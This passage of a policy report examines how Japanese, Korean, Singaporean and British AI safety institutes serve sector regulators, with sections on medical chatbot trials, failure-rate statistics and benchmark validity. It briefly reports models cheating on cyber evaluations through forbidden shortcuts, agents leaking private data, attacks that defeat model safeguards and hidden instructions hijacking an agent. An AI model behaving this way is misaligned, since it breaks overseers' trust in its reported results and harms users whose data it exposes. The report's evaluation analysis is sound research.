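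Several council members are regulators. The health ministry oversees medicines and medical devices, the communications ministry oversees telecoms and broadcasting, and the transport ministry oversees aviation and road vehicles. Japan's institute already meets all three ministries, whereas Britain's would have to approach a different authority about each of these fields. But the published list of members omits the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks. The Japanese institute has studied how American companies, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cyber security, and it presented the results to council members at a study session. The FSA may have attended, but without a seat on the council it was not guaranteed an invitation.

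A seat on the council doesn't entitle a ministry to have a product tested, and there is no known procedure by which the health ministry could ask the institute to examine one. The institute had only about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. Three months earlier, the prime minister had called for a workforce of 200, the size of Britain's institute. In *AISIの活動紹介*, the institute's director, Murakami (村上, 2026), gave 60 as the next step. Even 60 would be fewer than five people for each of the 13 ministries and agencies, assuming none of them did international work.

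### Four working groups led by practitioners

In March 2025 the institute set up a working group to try out safety evaluation with businesses, and more than 30 organisations have joined. Nishimura (西村) says in *主催者挨拶* that the group has four subgroups, in which experts, mostly from private companies, choose realistic uses of AI, run trials and write guides. The ministries attend as observers.

| Subgroup | Leader | Subject of its work | Output |
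|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Ubie, a health technology company | Text-based AI products that are not medical devices | Evaluation guide with checklists |
| Robotics | AIST, a national research institute | A robot that carries goods in a café; a remotely operated mobile robot | Evaluation guide for developers and providers |
| Data quality | IPA | Effect of data quality on AI answers, including data from the official gazette | Updated guidebook and a checklist |
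| Conformity assessment | The institute | Teams of people and AI-equipped machines | Report on how certification might work |

The healthcare subgroup's members include the mental health app maker Awarefy, the medical companies CMIC and MICIN, and the food company Ajinomoto. Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) applies the institute's ten general headings, such as privacy and fairness, to five phases of a product's life, from design to operation. It is a guide to system-level testing, because it defines the product as everything that reaches the user, including databases, screens and disclaimers.

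The testing company SherLOCK, a contributor, described why general tests are not enough. It gave scenarios from medical practice to models that had passed generic safety tests. In one scenario about a specific disease, a model recommended self-diagnosis, which the company considered too serious to overlook. SherLOCK gave no failure rate and sells this kind of testing, so its account shows that such errors occur but not how often.

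The guide's main limit for a regulator is that it excludes software that counts as a medical device, such as a tool that supports diagnosis, because Japanese law already requires approval or certification for those products. The subgroup's main output therefore does not cover the health ministry's most important decisions about medical AI. The guide is more useful for products that are close to being medical devices. For example, a user might ask a chatbot sold for general health advice which disease they have, and so use it as a diagnostic tool. The guide tells companies to plan for this kind of unintended use.

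Awarefy's experience suggests that a disclaimer won't settle whether an app has become a medical device. The company tells users that its app is not for treatment, and instructs the app to direct people in danger to specialists. Some users reply that they turned to AI because they couldn't get help anywhere else. A ministry classifying such an app would want to know how often these conversations happen, and the guide's checklists could at least prompt companies to keep records.

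The robotics subgroup meets jointly with an industry body, the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative. Participating companies include Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Panasonic. Japan AISI plans to base a future standard on simulated environments and virtual scenarios, with separate assessments for each type of robot (Japan AISI, 2026). Simulation suits delivery robots well because testers can repeatedly check how a robot responds to a child running across its path without putting anyone at risk.

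The conformity assessment subgroup consists of six organisations that accredit certifiers, issue certificates, write standards or do research. Japan AISI's *Activity Report (Summary)* (2026) describes the subgroup's case study, which concerns people and AI working towards a shared goal. The members listed six things that an assessor might examine: the service, the machine, the team, the people, the organisation, and the interaction between people and AI. Some members thought that the six did not all need separate assessments. They suggested that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could cover the organisation, its teams and their interaction with AI, while other assessments covered the machine and the people.

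For the clinics' triage tool, one certificate would confirm that the clinic trains its staff and reviews its errors, another that the software sorts messages accurately, and a third that the nurse is competent to check them. A regulator could accept the three together as evidence about the service. But the service could still fail with all three certificates valid, for example if the software flagged so many messages that a competent nurse stopped reading them carefully. The subgroup has not yet built a scheme, and in 2026 it planned to bring in the companies that would be assessed.

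### What Japanese ministries have used

The health ministry is not known to have adopted the healthcare guide. In June 2026 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked it to move in that direction. *AI 駆動型の健康・医療基盤への構造転換に向けた提言* (2026) proposed a team under the health minister, with the institute among its partners. One suggested task was to write rules on the safety, performance and fairness of medical AI, drawing on the institute's guidelines. A party's request to government is weaker evidence than an agreement between the ministry and the institute.

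An earlier guide shows how a company document can gain official standing. Inoue (井上, 2026), who leads the healthcare subgroup, recounts in *ヘルスケア領域における生成AIの社会実装と業界におけるルールメイキング* that an industry alliance published advice on generative AI for health businesses in January 2024. Three months later, the economy and communications ministries included it in their AI guidelines for business as a leading industry example. The health ministry could treat the new guide the same way, but a mention as good practice would still be much weaker than a condition of approval.

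The institute compiled a paper on known attacks against AI systems, and the communications ministry's subcommittee on AI security took it as reference material at its first meeting. This is delivery, the third of the four grades. The paper would reach the fourth grade if the ministry relied on it in a requirement for telecoms companies or in a decision about one of them.

Japan responded to Mythos much as Britain did. On 18 May 2026 the government announced a package of cyber security measures called Project YATA-Shield. A summary on the health ministry's website, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* (MHLW), lists technical support from the institute among the measures, along with early work in finance that other sectors would then copy. In June FSA (2026) asked financial institutions to take short-term measures, with top executives directly involved, to prepare for an expected surge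 in newly discovered vulnerabilities and software updates. A working group had compiled these measures, but whether the institute contributed to them is not publicly known.

In the clearest official use of an institute's test in Japan, the government cited the British institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview in a notice to operators of critical infrastructure, also on the MHLW website, that urged them to attend to the basics of cyber security. The notice comes close to the fourth grade, because officials used a named test to support advice to organisations that ministries regulate. It was a request, not an order, but it named the institute, unlike the main text of the British financial authorities' joint statement. Japanese officials could use the evaluation without an agreement because the British institute had published it.

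### Korea's AI Basic Act and medical devices

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, which gives it ready access to engineers. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the science ministry oversees the institute, coordinates AI policy and enforces the AI Basic Act. Other regulators are expected to continue handling AI questions in their own fields.

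South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. According to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, the Act provides a legal basis for an AI safety institute, which the British and American institutes still lack. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Act would take effect on 22 January 2026 and apply to high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency about generative AI.

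The part of Korea's AI Basic Act that matters most to sector regulators is its category of high-impact AI. The Act defines this, in a translation by CSET, an American research centre, as AI that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields. Baker Botts, a law firm, lists these fields as energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear power, biometrics in criminal investigations, recruitment, loan screening, transport, public services and school education. The Act takes its definitions for several of them from existing law. For example, it uses the Medical Devices Act's definition of a medical device, so a decision about the scope of that law also affects the scope of the AI Basic Act.

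A Korean company wanting to sell software that uses generative AI to draft chest X-ray reports has to deal with two ministries. Korea's AI safety institute has no known fixed role with either.

| Question | Who tests or advises | Who decides | What the institute could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the software a medical device? | The company describes its intended use | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Little, because the question is mainly legal |
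| Is it high-impact AI? | An expert committee may advise | Science ministry, if it confirms the status | Advice on how the underlying model could affect patients |
| Is it safe and effective enough to sell? | The company supplies test and clinical evidence | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Tests of the underlying model, or advice on test design |
| Does it still work after an update? | The company and hospitals monitor it | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Repeated tests, if someone gives it the task and the access |

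Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has built up its own expertise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the ministry's guidance on generative-AI medical devices gives examples of products that qualify and lists the material a company must submit. In December 2024 the ministry and Singapore's Health Sciences Authority jointly published principles for clinical trials of machine-learning devices. The two regulators thus shared knowledge directly on a subject that neither country's safety institute specialises in.

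The institute might contribute most in the area covered by the last row of the table. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours light regulation, addressed this gap before the Act came into force. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could test AI already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. It also wanted each ministry to set measurable outcomes for AI in its field, in place of extensive self-assessment and risk reports.

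For the X-ray software, the medical regulator might set a maximum share of collapsed lungs that the draft reports may miss, and the institute might measure that share in several hospitals every six months. This would give the regulator far better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures. But the institute would need patient records, radiologists to establish the correct answers, and enough staff to repeat the work for many products. The regulator would also still need the company's paperwork, because if the share of missed cases rose, it would have to find out what the company had changed and who had approved it. The case for testing products after sale is therefore stronger than the case for replacing documentation with tests.

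### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 Singapore began testing finished applications on a larger scale. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates communications and media and also promotes the digital industry. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Hong Kong and the United States.

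Each deployer worked with one or two testers. Some deployers had already found a tester, and the foundation introduced others to one. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in live use, though seven of these were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most helped internal specialist staff, and five served customers or citizens. A person checked or completed the work in 12 of the 17 applications. The most common uses were summarising text, answering questions from a store of documents, and extracting data. Few applications worked as agents.

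Five of the applications were for financial work and three came from health or pharmaceutical organisations, so nearly half were in strictly regulated sectors. The following five show the range.

| Deployer | Application | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered, a bank | Drafts emails for wealth managers to send to clients | PwC |
| UOB, a bank | Answers staff questions | PwC |
| Tookitaki, a compliance software company | Assists with anti-money-laundering work | Resaro |
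| Synapxe, the public health technology agency | Answers the public's questions in the HealthHub app | AIDX |
| Changi General Hospital | Summarises medical reports | Softserve |

The AI Verify Foundation started from the view that most AI testing examined model safety, while companies needed to know whether whole applications were reliable. It pointed out that connecting a model to an organisation's data and systems adds places where something can fail, and that a clinical application can tolerate less error than a customer service chatbot.

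The participants found it hard to narrow a general risk down to a specific test. TechNode Global reported that the recommended remedy was to involve subject experts throughout an application's life. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, similarly reported that human experts were essential from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For the hospital's summariser, for example, a test that counts omissions would give the same score to a summary that leaves out one of six normal blood pressure readings and a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. It takes a doctor to specify that the second omission is dangerous.

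The pilot is better evidence for these lessons about method than for any general claim about safety, because the organisations volunteered, some kept their names or applications confidential, and most had chosen uses in which staff could catch errors. Regulators should expect worse results from companies reluctant to take part, or from AI agents that act without a human check.

### How Singapore's public bodies divide the work

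Singapore's institute, which is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, did not run the pilot. Its best-documented work is research and joint tests with other countries. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA work with companies and handle application testing and tools. The Monetary Authority of Singapore supervises banks and does its own work on AI risk, and the Health Sciences Authority regulates medical devices. Synapxe and the public hospitals build or use health applications, so in the pilot they were deployers that needed a tester.

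This division keeps responsibilities clear, but the bodies may share little information. The foundation's published list of participants includes two banks but not the Monetary Authority, and the hospital but not the Health Sciences Authority. No known agreement gives either regulator access to the pilot's test results. Standard Chartered could show its supervisor PwC's findings on the email tool, and a supervisor who knew about the pilot could ask for them. The supervisor would most want to know whether any draft exaggerated an investment's likely return or recommended a product that was too risky for the client. PwC may have tested for this, depending on what it agreed with the bank.

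After the pilot, AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* described plans for a continuing forum and possibly an assurance clinic. The foundation also planned to build the pilot's findings and the voluntary starter kit into its open-source testing software. The first members of another cohort had already joined. If the Monetary Authority or the Health Sciences Authority suggested test questions for future cohorts, they would get evidence more relevant to their own decisions with very little effort.

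### The network's joint tests of AI agents

Members of the institutes' international network have tested models together since it began. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trial that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting. A second exercise compared test methods across languages. The third, in 2025, covered AI agents.

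According to the AI Security Institute, the joint testing exercise had two strands, one on cyber security led by Britain and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information led by Singapore. In the Singaporean strand, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages. They also examined how well models could judge an agent's behaviour, since people can't read every step of thousands of runs. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the exercise as a step towards a common approach to multilingual testing.

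The institutes cared more about what they learned about testing methods than about the models' scores, because agent testing was so new. They found that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI suggested that an agent might misjudge how private a fact was or who would read its message, or might invent information. Automated and human judges could also disagree, because people differ about what is appropriate to share in a given setting.

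South Korea and Singapore studied the problem in a smaller exercise with 12 realistic tasks in areas such as office work and customer service. Singapore AISI reported that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data along the way. In a hypothetical case, an agent completes 10 of the 12 tasks but discloses private information in 3 of those 10. A company could truthfully advertise its success rate as 83 per cent, even though the agent completed only 58 per cent of the tasks safely.

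These subjects are more relevant to sector regulators than weapons knowledge is. A data-protection authority could adapt the 12 tasks to a retailer's customer service agent, and a bank supervisor could adapt them to an agent that handles complaints. Testing in several languages is also useful, because a bank in Singapore or Kenya may serve customers in languages that a developer has tested little. The scores are poor evidence about any particular product, because they come from a few models in artificial settings and a retailer can change the result by limiting which customer records its agent can open. No sector regulator is known to have used the exercises.

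### Whether the programmes serve regulators or industry

The organisers have been open about their interest in AI adoption. The full title of Japan AISI's *Vision Paper* (2025) for the working groups presents safety evaluation as a way to promote AI use. The healthcare subgroup wrote that its main concern in future rule-making was to keep excessive regulation from stifling innovation. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists a viable market for outside testing among the pilot's goals. The guides were mainly for companies, which held most of the seats in the Japanese healthcare and robotics subgroups.

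On present evidence, the programmes mainly serve industry adoption. Companies have already received guides, tests and introductions to testers, while the evidence of help for regulators consists mostly of statements of purpose. Murakami included technical support for drafting voluntary rules and, where necessary, binding law in the Japanese institute's strategy. The healthcare guide ends by stating an intention to work with government and regulators on practical rules. Ministries with regulatory powers also observe the working groups and sit on the council.

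Regulators can still gain from these programmes. A company that has tested its chatbot with doctors will bring better evidence to a medical regulator than one that has only a developer's benchmark scores. Companies also have products, data and users that a 30-person institute lacks, and they might share less if every test could lead to a penalty.

The greater danger is that companies will also decide what counts as a good test. Ubie leads the group that wrote the guide for products like Ubie's, and some deployers in Singapore chose their own testers. A company has little reason to propose a test its own product would fail, though neither fact shows that the work is biased. Japan's health ministry is well placed to correct this because it already observes the healthcare subgroup. It could ask for a test of how often health chatbots give users a diagnosis, and publish the rate at which it would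 start to treat a chatbot as a medical device.

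## Why tests of frontier models often do not answer a sector regulator's question

Safety institutes mostly study what a frontier model could do when skilled or hostile people use it, while a regulator usually wants to know how often a particular product fails the people who rely on it. For example, to decide whether a chatbot gives users a diagnosis too often, Japan's health ministry would need a test that measures how often this happens, and safety institutes seldom run such tests.

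| | Typical test of a frontier model | Typical question from a sector regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Severe misuse or loss of human control | Everyday errors and unfair treatment |
| Object | The model | A finished product and its users |
| Quantity | The best the model can do | How often the product fails |
| Population | Tasks that the evaluator chose | The patients or customers the product serves |
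| Time | Around the model's release | Years of use, with updates |

A test can match a regulator's question in some of these respects but not in others. The test in the worked example on credit advice examined a finished product and counted everyday errors, but its 200 invented messages might not resemble what the bank's customers write.

### Severe hazards and everyday errors

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. It covers cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, work without supervision, escape from human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as persuasion and emotional dependence. In work closer to a financial regulator's field, the institute classified more than 1,000 public software connections that let AI agents use financial tools, and found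 that a growing share allowed agents to carry out transactions themselves. This finding can help a regulator decide where to look, but it does not measure how often an agent pays the wrong person.

The priorities were similar in 2026. Most of the AI Security Institute's posts on its evaluations that year covered cyber security, attacks on safeguards, misbehaving agents or biology. A few covered other subjects, such as fraud, flattery by chatbots and productivity at work.

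The UK AI Safety Institute has shown that it can test for unfairness. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a test in which the institute asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent. An equality regulator would still have to test the careers software that schools use, but it would know what to look for. The institute did this work before it decided not to focus on bias.

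In May 2024 *Safety first?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that the British approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for more tests of AI in its context of use, carried out with sector regulators, and for legal powers to replace voluntary access. Three months earlier, the government's AI safety institute had written that its evaluations were not comprehensive safety assessments, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that the results could serve as an early warning. The two institutes therefore agreed that a good result proves little, but disagreed about what the government's institute should spend its time on. A regulator who accepted such a result as clearance for a product would be going against the government institute's own advice.

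### From a model's answer to a patient's decision

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when people use a model to help make decisions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine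 or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, compared with people helped by a model. Random guessing among the five courses of action would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

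The conversations show where information was lost between the participants and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their score when they had the full scenario. They typically offered about two suggestions, and participants often failed to pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

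Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a subject where its users scored below 20 per cent. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, but the scenarios in which they did poorly were not the ones in which real people did poorly. A regulator that hopes to save money by simulating users would therefore need to check the simulation against real people before relying on it.

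The trial has two main limits. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it worse. The trial also used old models, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

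### Evidence from newer models

No known study has repeated the trial with models from late 2026, but several have tested parts of the problem. Medical exams now barely distinguish the best models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86 per cent of 1,273 questions correctly in October.

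A product's design can help obtain some of the information users leave out. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew more information out of the user, for example by asking the questions a doctor would ask, and were on average about 28 per cent more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the model's five most likely diagnoses included the one a health professional had given the user. Because all five versions used the same model, a test of the model alone would have given them the same score.

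The researchers did this work at Google, relied on users to report their own diagnoses, and didn't measure whether people went to hospital when they should have. Still, the study suggests that part of the loss in the British trial came from letting patients decide what to mention. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 American adults, also suggests this. Clinicians rated conversations as more comprehensive when agents followed a set structure than when a chatbot had minimal instructions, and rated safety similarly high in both.

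The information a product gives its model also matters. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), seven older models answered questions about wound care. Their average error rate fell from 68 to 55 per cent when they also received details of the procedure and the patient's aftercare handout.

Doctors, too, fail to use everything a model offers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since extended to 2026 models, tested AI systems on cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Among 101 American physicians who also worked on the cases, those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than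 those with conventional resources, but they often left out the model's useful recommendations and scored lower than many AI systems alone.

These results make it likely that a well-designed product with a current model would do better than the chatbots of 2024. But they don't show how much better its users would do, which a regulator assessing the clinics' triage tool needs to know.

### The best result and the failure rate

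An institute looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do. A few successes are enough to justify a warning, as when Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, and the British institute warns that its tests may still underestimate the maximum. A company that sells a triage tool pays for the computing used for each message, so it may choose a cheaper setting than the institute would.

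To estimate a failure rate, a regulator has to run many ordinary cases and count the bad results. Rare failures take a surprising number. If a tool fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

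The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good when n is large, so the figure for 10 trials below comes from the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A service that handles a million messages a year would have 10,000 failures at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and 100 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To support the lower rate, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a doctor took two minutes to check each reply, the checking would take 1,000 hours.

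The UK institute usually runs each task ten times. This suits its purpose, and averaging over many tasks makes its overall scores much more precise than ten runs of one task would. But if a model passes all ten runs of a single task, its true failure rate on that task could still be one in four.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that the failure rate stays the same, that the cases are a random sample of those the tool will encounter, and that the evaluator notices every failure. As in the credit example, repeating a message may add little. Sending 30 messages ten times each could support a bound of only about 10 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. If the grader misses a quarter of the errors, as the grader in that example did, the bound for 300 independent trials rises from 1 to 1.3 per cent. If the grader instead catches every error and finds one failure among the 300,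 the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

A small study with no recorded failures proves little, even when it takes place in a real clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance. With only 98 patients, that result is still consistent with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3 per cent. The physicians also corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, so the result depends on what counts as a failure. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

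### A different mix of patients

An accurate failure rate can still mislead a regulator if it was measured on the wrong group of people. In another invented example, the triage tool gets 1 per cent of routine messages wrong and 20 per cent of complex ones, such as those from patients with several illnesses. Two clinics that install it will have different overall failure rates if one receives a larger share of complex messages.

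| Clinic | Share of complex messages | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | One tenth | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% | 2.9% |
| Clinic for older patients | Six tenths | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% | 12.4% |

The software is identical, but the second clinic has more than four times as many errors per message. A regulator who approved the tool based on the first clinic's results would not expect this. Even at the general practice, about 70 per cent of the errors come from complex messages, which make up a tenth of the total.

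The example assumes that the tool makes errors at the same two rates in both clinics and that everyone agrees which messages are complex. If both assumptions hold, the company can report the two rates separately, and each clinic can work out its own total. If older patients also describe their symptoms differently, the rates themselves may change, and measuring that change requires a test with those patients.

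Published results show the same effect. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time. It was right on 97 per cent of the non-emergency cases that needed a doctor and in every run of the two emergencies, but its totals imply that it was right on only about 15 per cent of the cases that people could safely manage at home. Those cases made up 29 per cent of the descriptions. If they made up half of a service's cases and the rest were non-emergencies that needed a doctor, the same model would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

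Evaluators of frontier models need tasks hard enough to separate one strong model from another, and ordinary messages to a clinic would include too many easy ones. They therefore use a harder mix of tasks. The resulting score is useful for comparing models, but it can't serve as an estimate of how well a model would handle the clinic's messages.

### Updates and years of use

The British institute calls its results a snapshot and notes that developers can change a model after release. It sometimes tests a model before release, or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

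A medical device may stay in use for years while the model inside it changes several times. Newer models are usually better, but they can be worse at a particular job. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement in advice on where to seek care across the 22 models, the latest of which was GPT-5.2. Every model except GPT-5 sent both emergency cases to emergency care in all runs. GPT-5 failed to do so in two or three of its 20 runs, depending on the setting. The study had only two emergency cases, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 is more dangerous. The evidence of excessive caution is stronger. Advice that was too urgent accounted for all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, 69 per cent of those by o4-mini-high, and 99 per cent of those by GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. A hospital could therefore see unnecessary visits rise after an update it was not told about.

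An update can also improve one part of a consultation and harm another, so a company that checks only the first part will miss the harm. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), GPT-4o asked repetitive questions at a rate of 10 per cent and GPT-5.5 at about 1 per cent. But GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history at a rate of 93 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4o.

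A regulator could deal with this by requiring the company to rerun a fixed, secret set of cases whenever the model changes. Use after sale can also provide far more cases than a test before release could. A network of clinics that received 1,000 messages a day would have about 30,000 in a month, enough to look for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. But someone has to find out what happened to the patients, because a missed emergency looks like an ordinary message until the patient arrives at hospital.

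### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even a test that uses the right product and the right patients may not measure what its name suggests. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. A medical exam has low construct validity as a test of patient safety if a model can pass it and still give patients advice they can't use.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined this problem in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

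| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were open to dispute | 47.8% of those given |
| Benchmarks that used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Benchmarks that chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Papers that gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

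Disputed definitions are a particular problem for regulators. "Harmlessness", one of the review's examples, might mean refusing to explain how to build a bomb, while a medicines regulator would think first of a missed infection. The review covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that institutes build. But it lists the UK AI Security Institute among its affiliations, so the institute's researchers know the problem well. They have also met a version of it in their own work. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model can get credit for a skill it didn't use if it reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut.

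A test of a product can also fail to answer a regulator's question. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 descriptions of patients, each under 16 test conditions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52 per cent of the emergencies. This result seems close to what a medical regulator would want to know, but the researchers made the tool choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

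Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. On their own description of an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Free answers looked worse, however, on the original descriptions. The 52 per cent figure rested on variants of just four descriptions. On the basic versions of those four, six models from 2026 fell short in 17 per cent of responses in the original format and in 50 per cent when they answered freely.

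All the apparent failures in free answers were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the graders recorded as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told patients to go to hospital if a further check gave a bad result. The regulator has to make a medical judgement about whether such advice is dangerous before counting failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they didn't show that it was safe, but their work shows that a regulator should ask for results in more than one format before relying on a number like 52 per cent.

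### What one frontier test can tell many regulators

One advantage of frontier tests over product tests is that a single finding can serve as a warning to many regulators, because a dangerous ability in a widely available model threatens banks, hospitals and water companies at the same time. The British financial authorities' response to AI-driven cyber-attacks, described earlier, shows how useful such a warning can be.

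Results from testing a model's safeguards also apply to products built on it, but weaknesses carry over more reliably than strengths. If an attacker can talk a model into helping with a crime, products built on it are probably vulnerable unless their makers have added protection, so a regulator can reasonably ask each maker what it has added. Strong safeguards on the model are less reassuring, because a company can weaken them by retraining the model or connecting it to new tools. The differences between models are large enough to matter. The British institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for some malicious requests, the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

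The case is stronger still because many products share a model. If 40 hospital suppliers build on one model, an institute that finds a weakness in it gives the regulator a reason to write to all 40, at a small fraction of the cost of testing each product. Such a weakness can also make all 40 products fail on the same kind of patient at the same time, which a regulator who examines suppliers one by one might not notice. The AI Security Institute also says that independent evaluators avoid developers' conflicts of interest and can give a fuller picture of a model than its developer's own tests.

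The table applies these points to questions that regulators might ask.

| Regulator's question | Does frontier testing answer it? | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a new model attack a weakly defended company network? | Fully, as a basis for a general warning | Nothing more for that purpose |
| Can experts defeat the underlying model's safeguards? | Fully, for the version tested | Confirmation that the public version has the same safeguards |
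| Would an AI-driven attack succeed against this bank? | Partly | Tests of the bank's own defences |
| Could hidden instructions hijack a retailer's email agent? | Partly | Tests with the data and tools the agent can reach |
| What should guidance tell firms to test for? | Partly | Records of common failures in the sector |
| Has a model update made this product less safe? | Partly | The same product test before and after the update |
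| How many emergencies will the triage tool miss at this clinic? | Not at all | A trial with the clinic's staff and patients |
| Does a lender's system treat similar applicants alike? | Not at all | Comparison of its decisions on matched applications |
| Why did this patient receive the wrong advice? | Not at all | Logs of the conversation and the version in use |
| Did the firm check its supplier's changes? | Not at all | The firm's records and interviews with managers |

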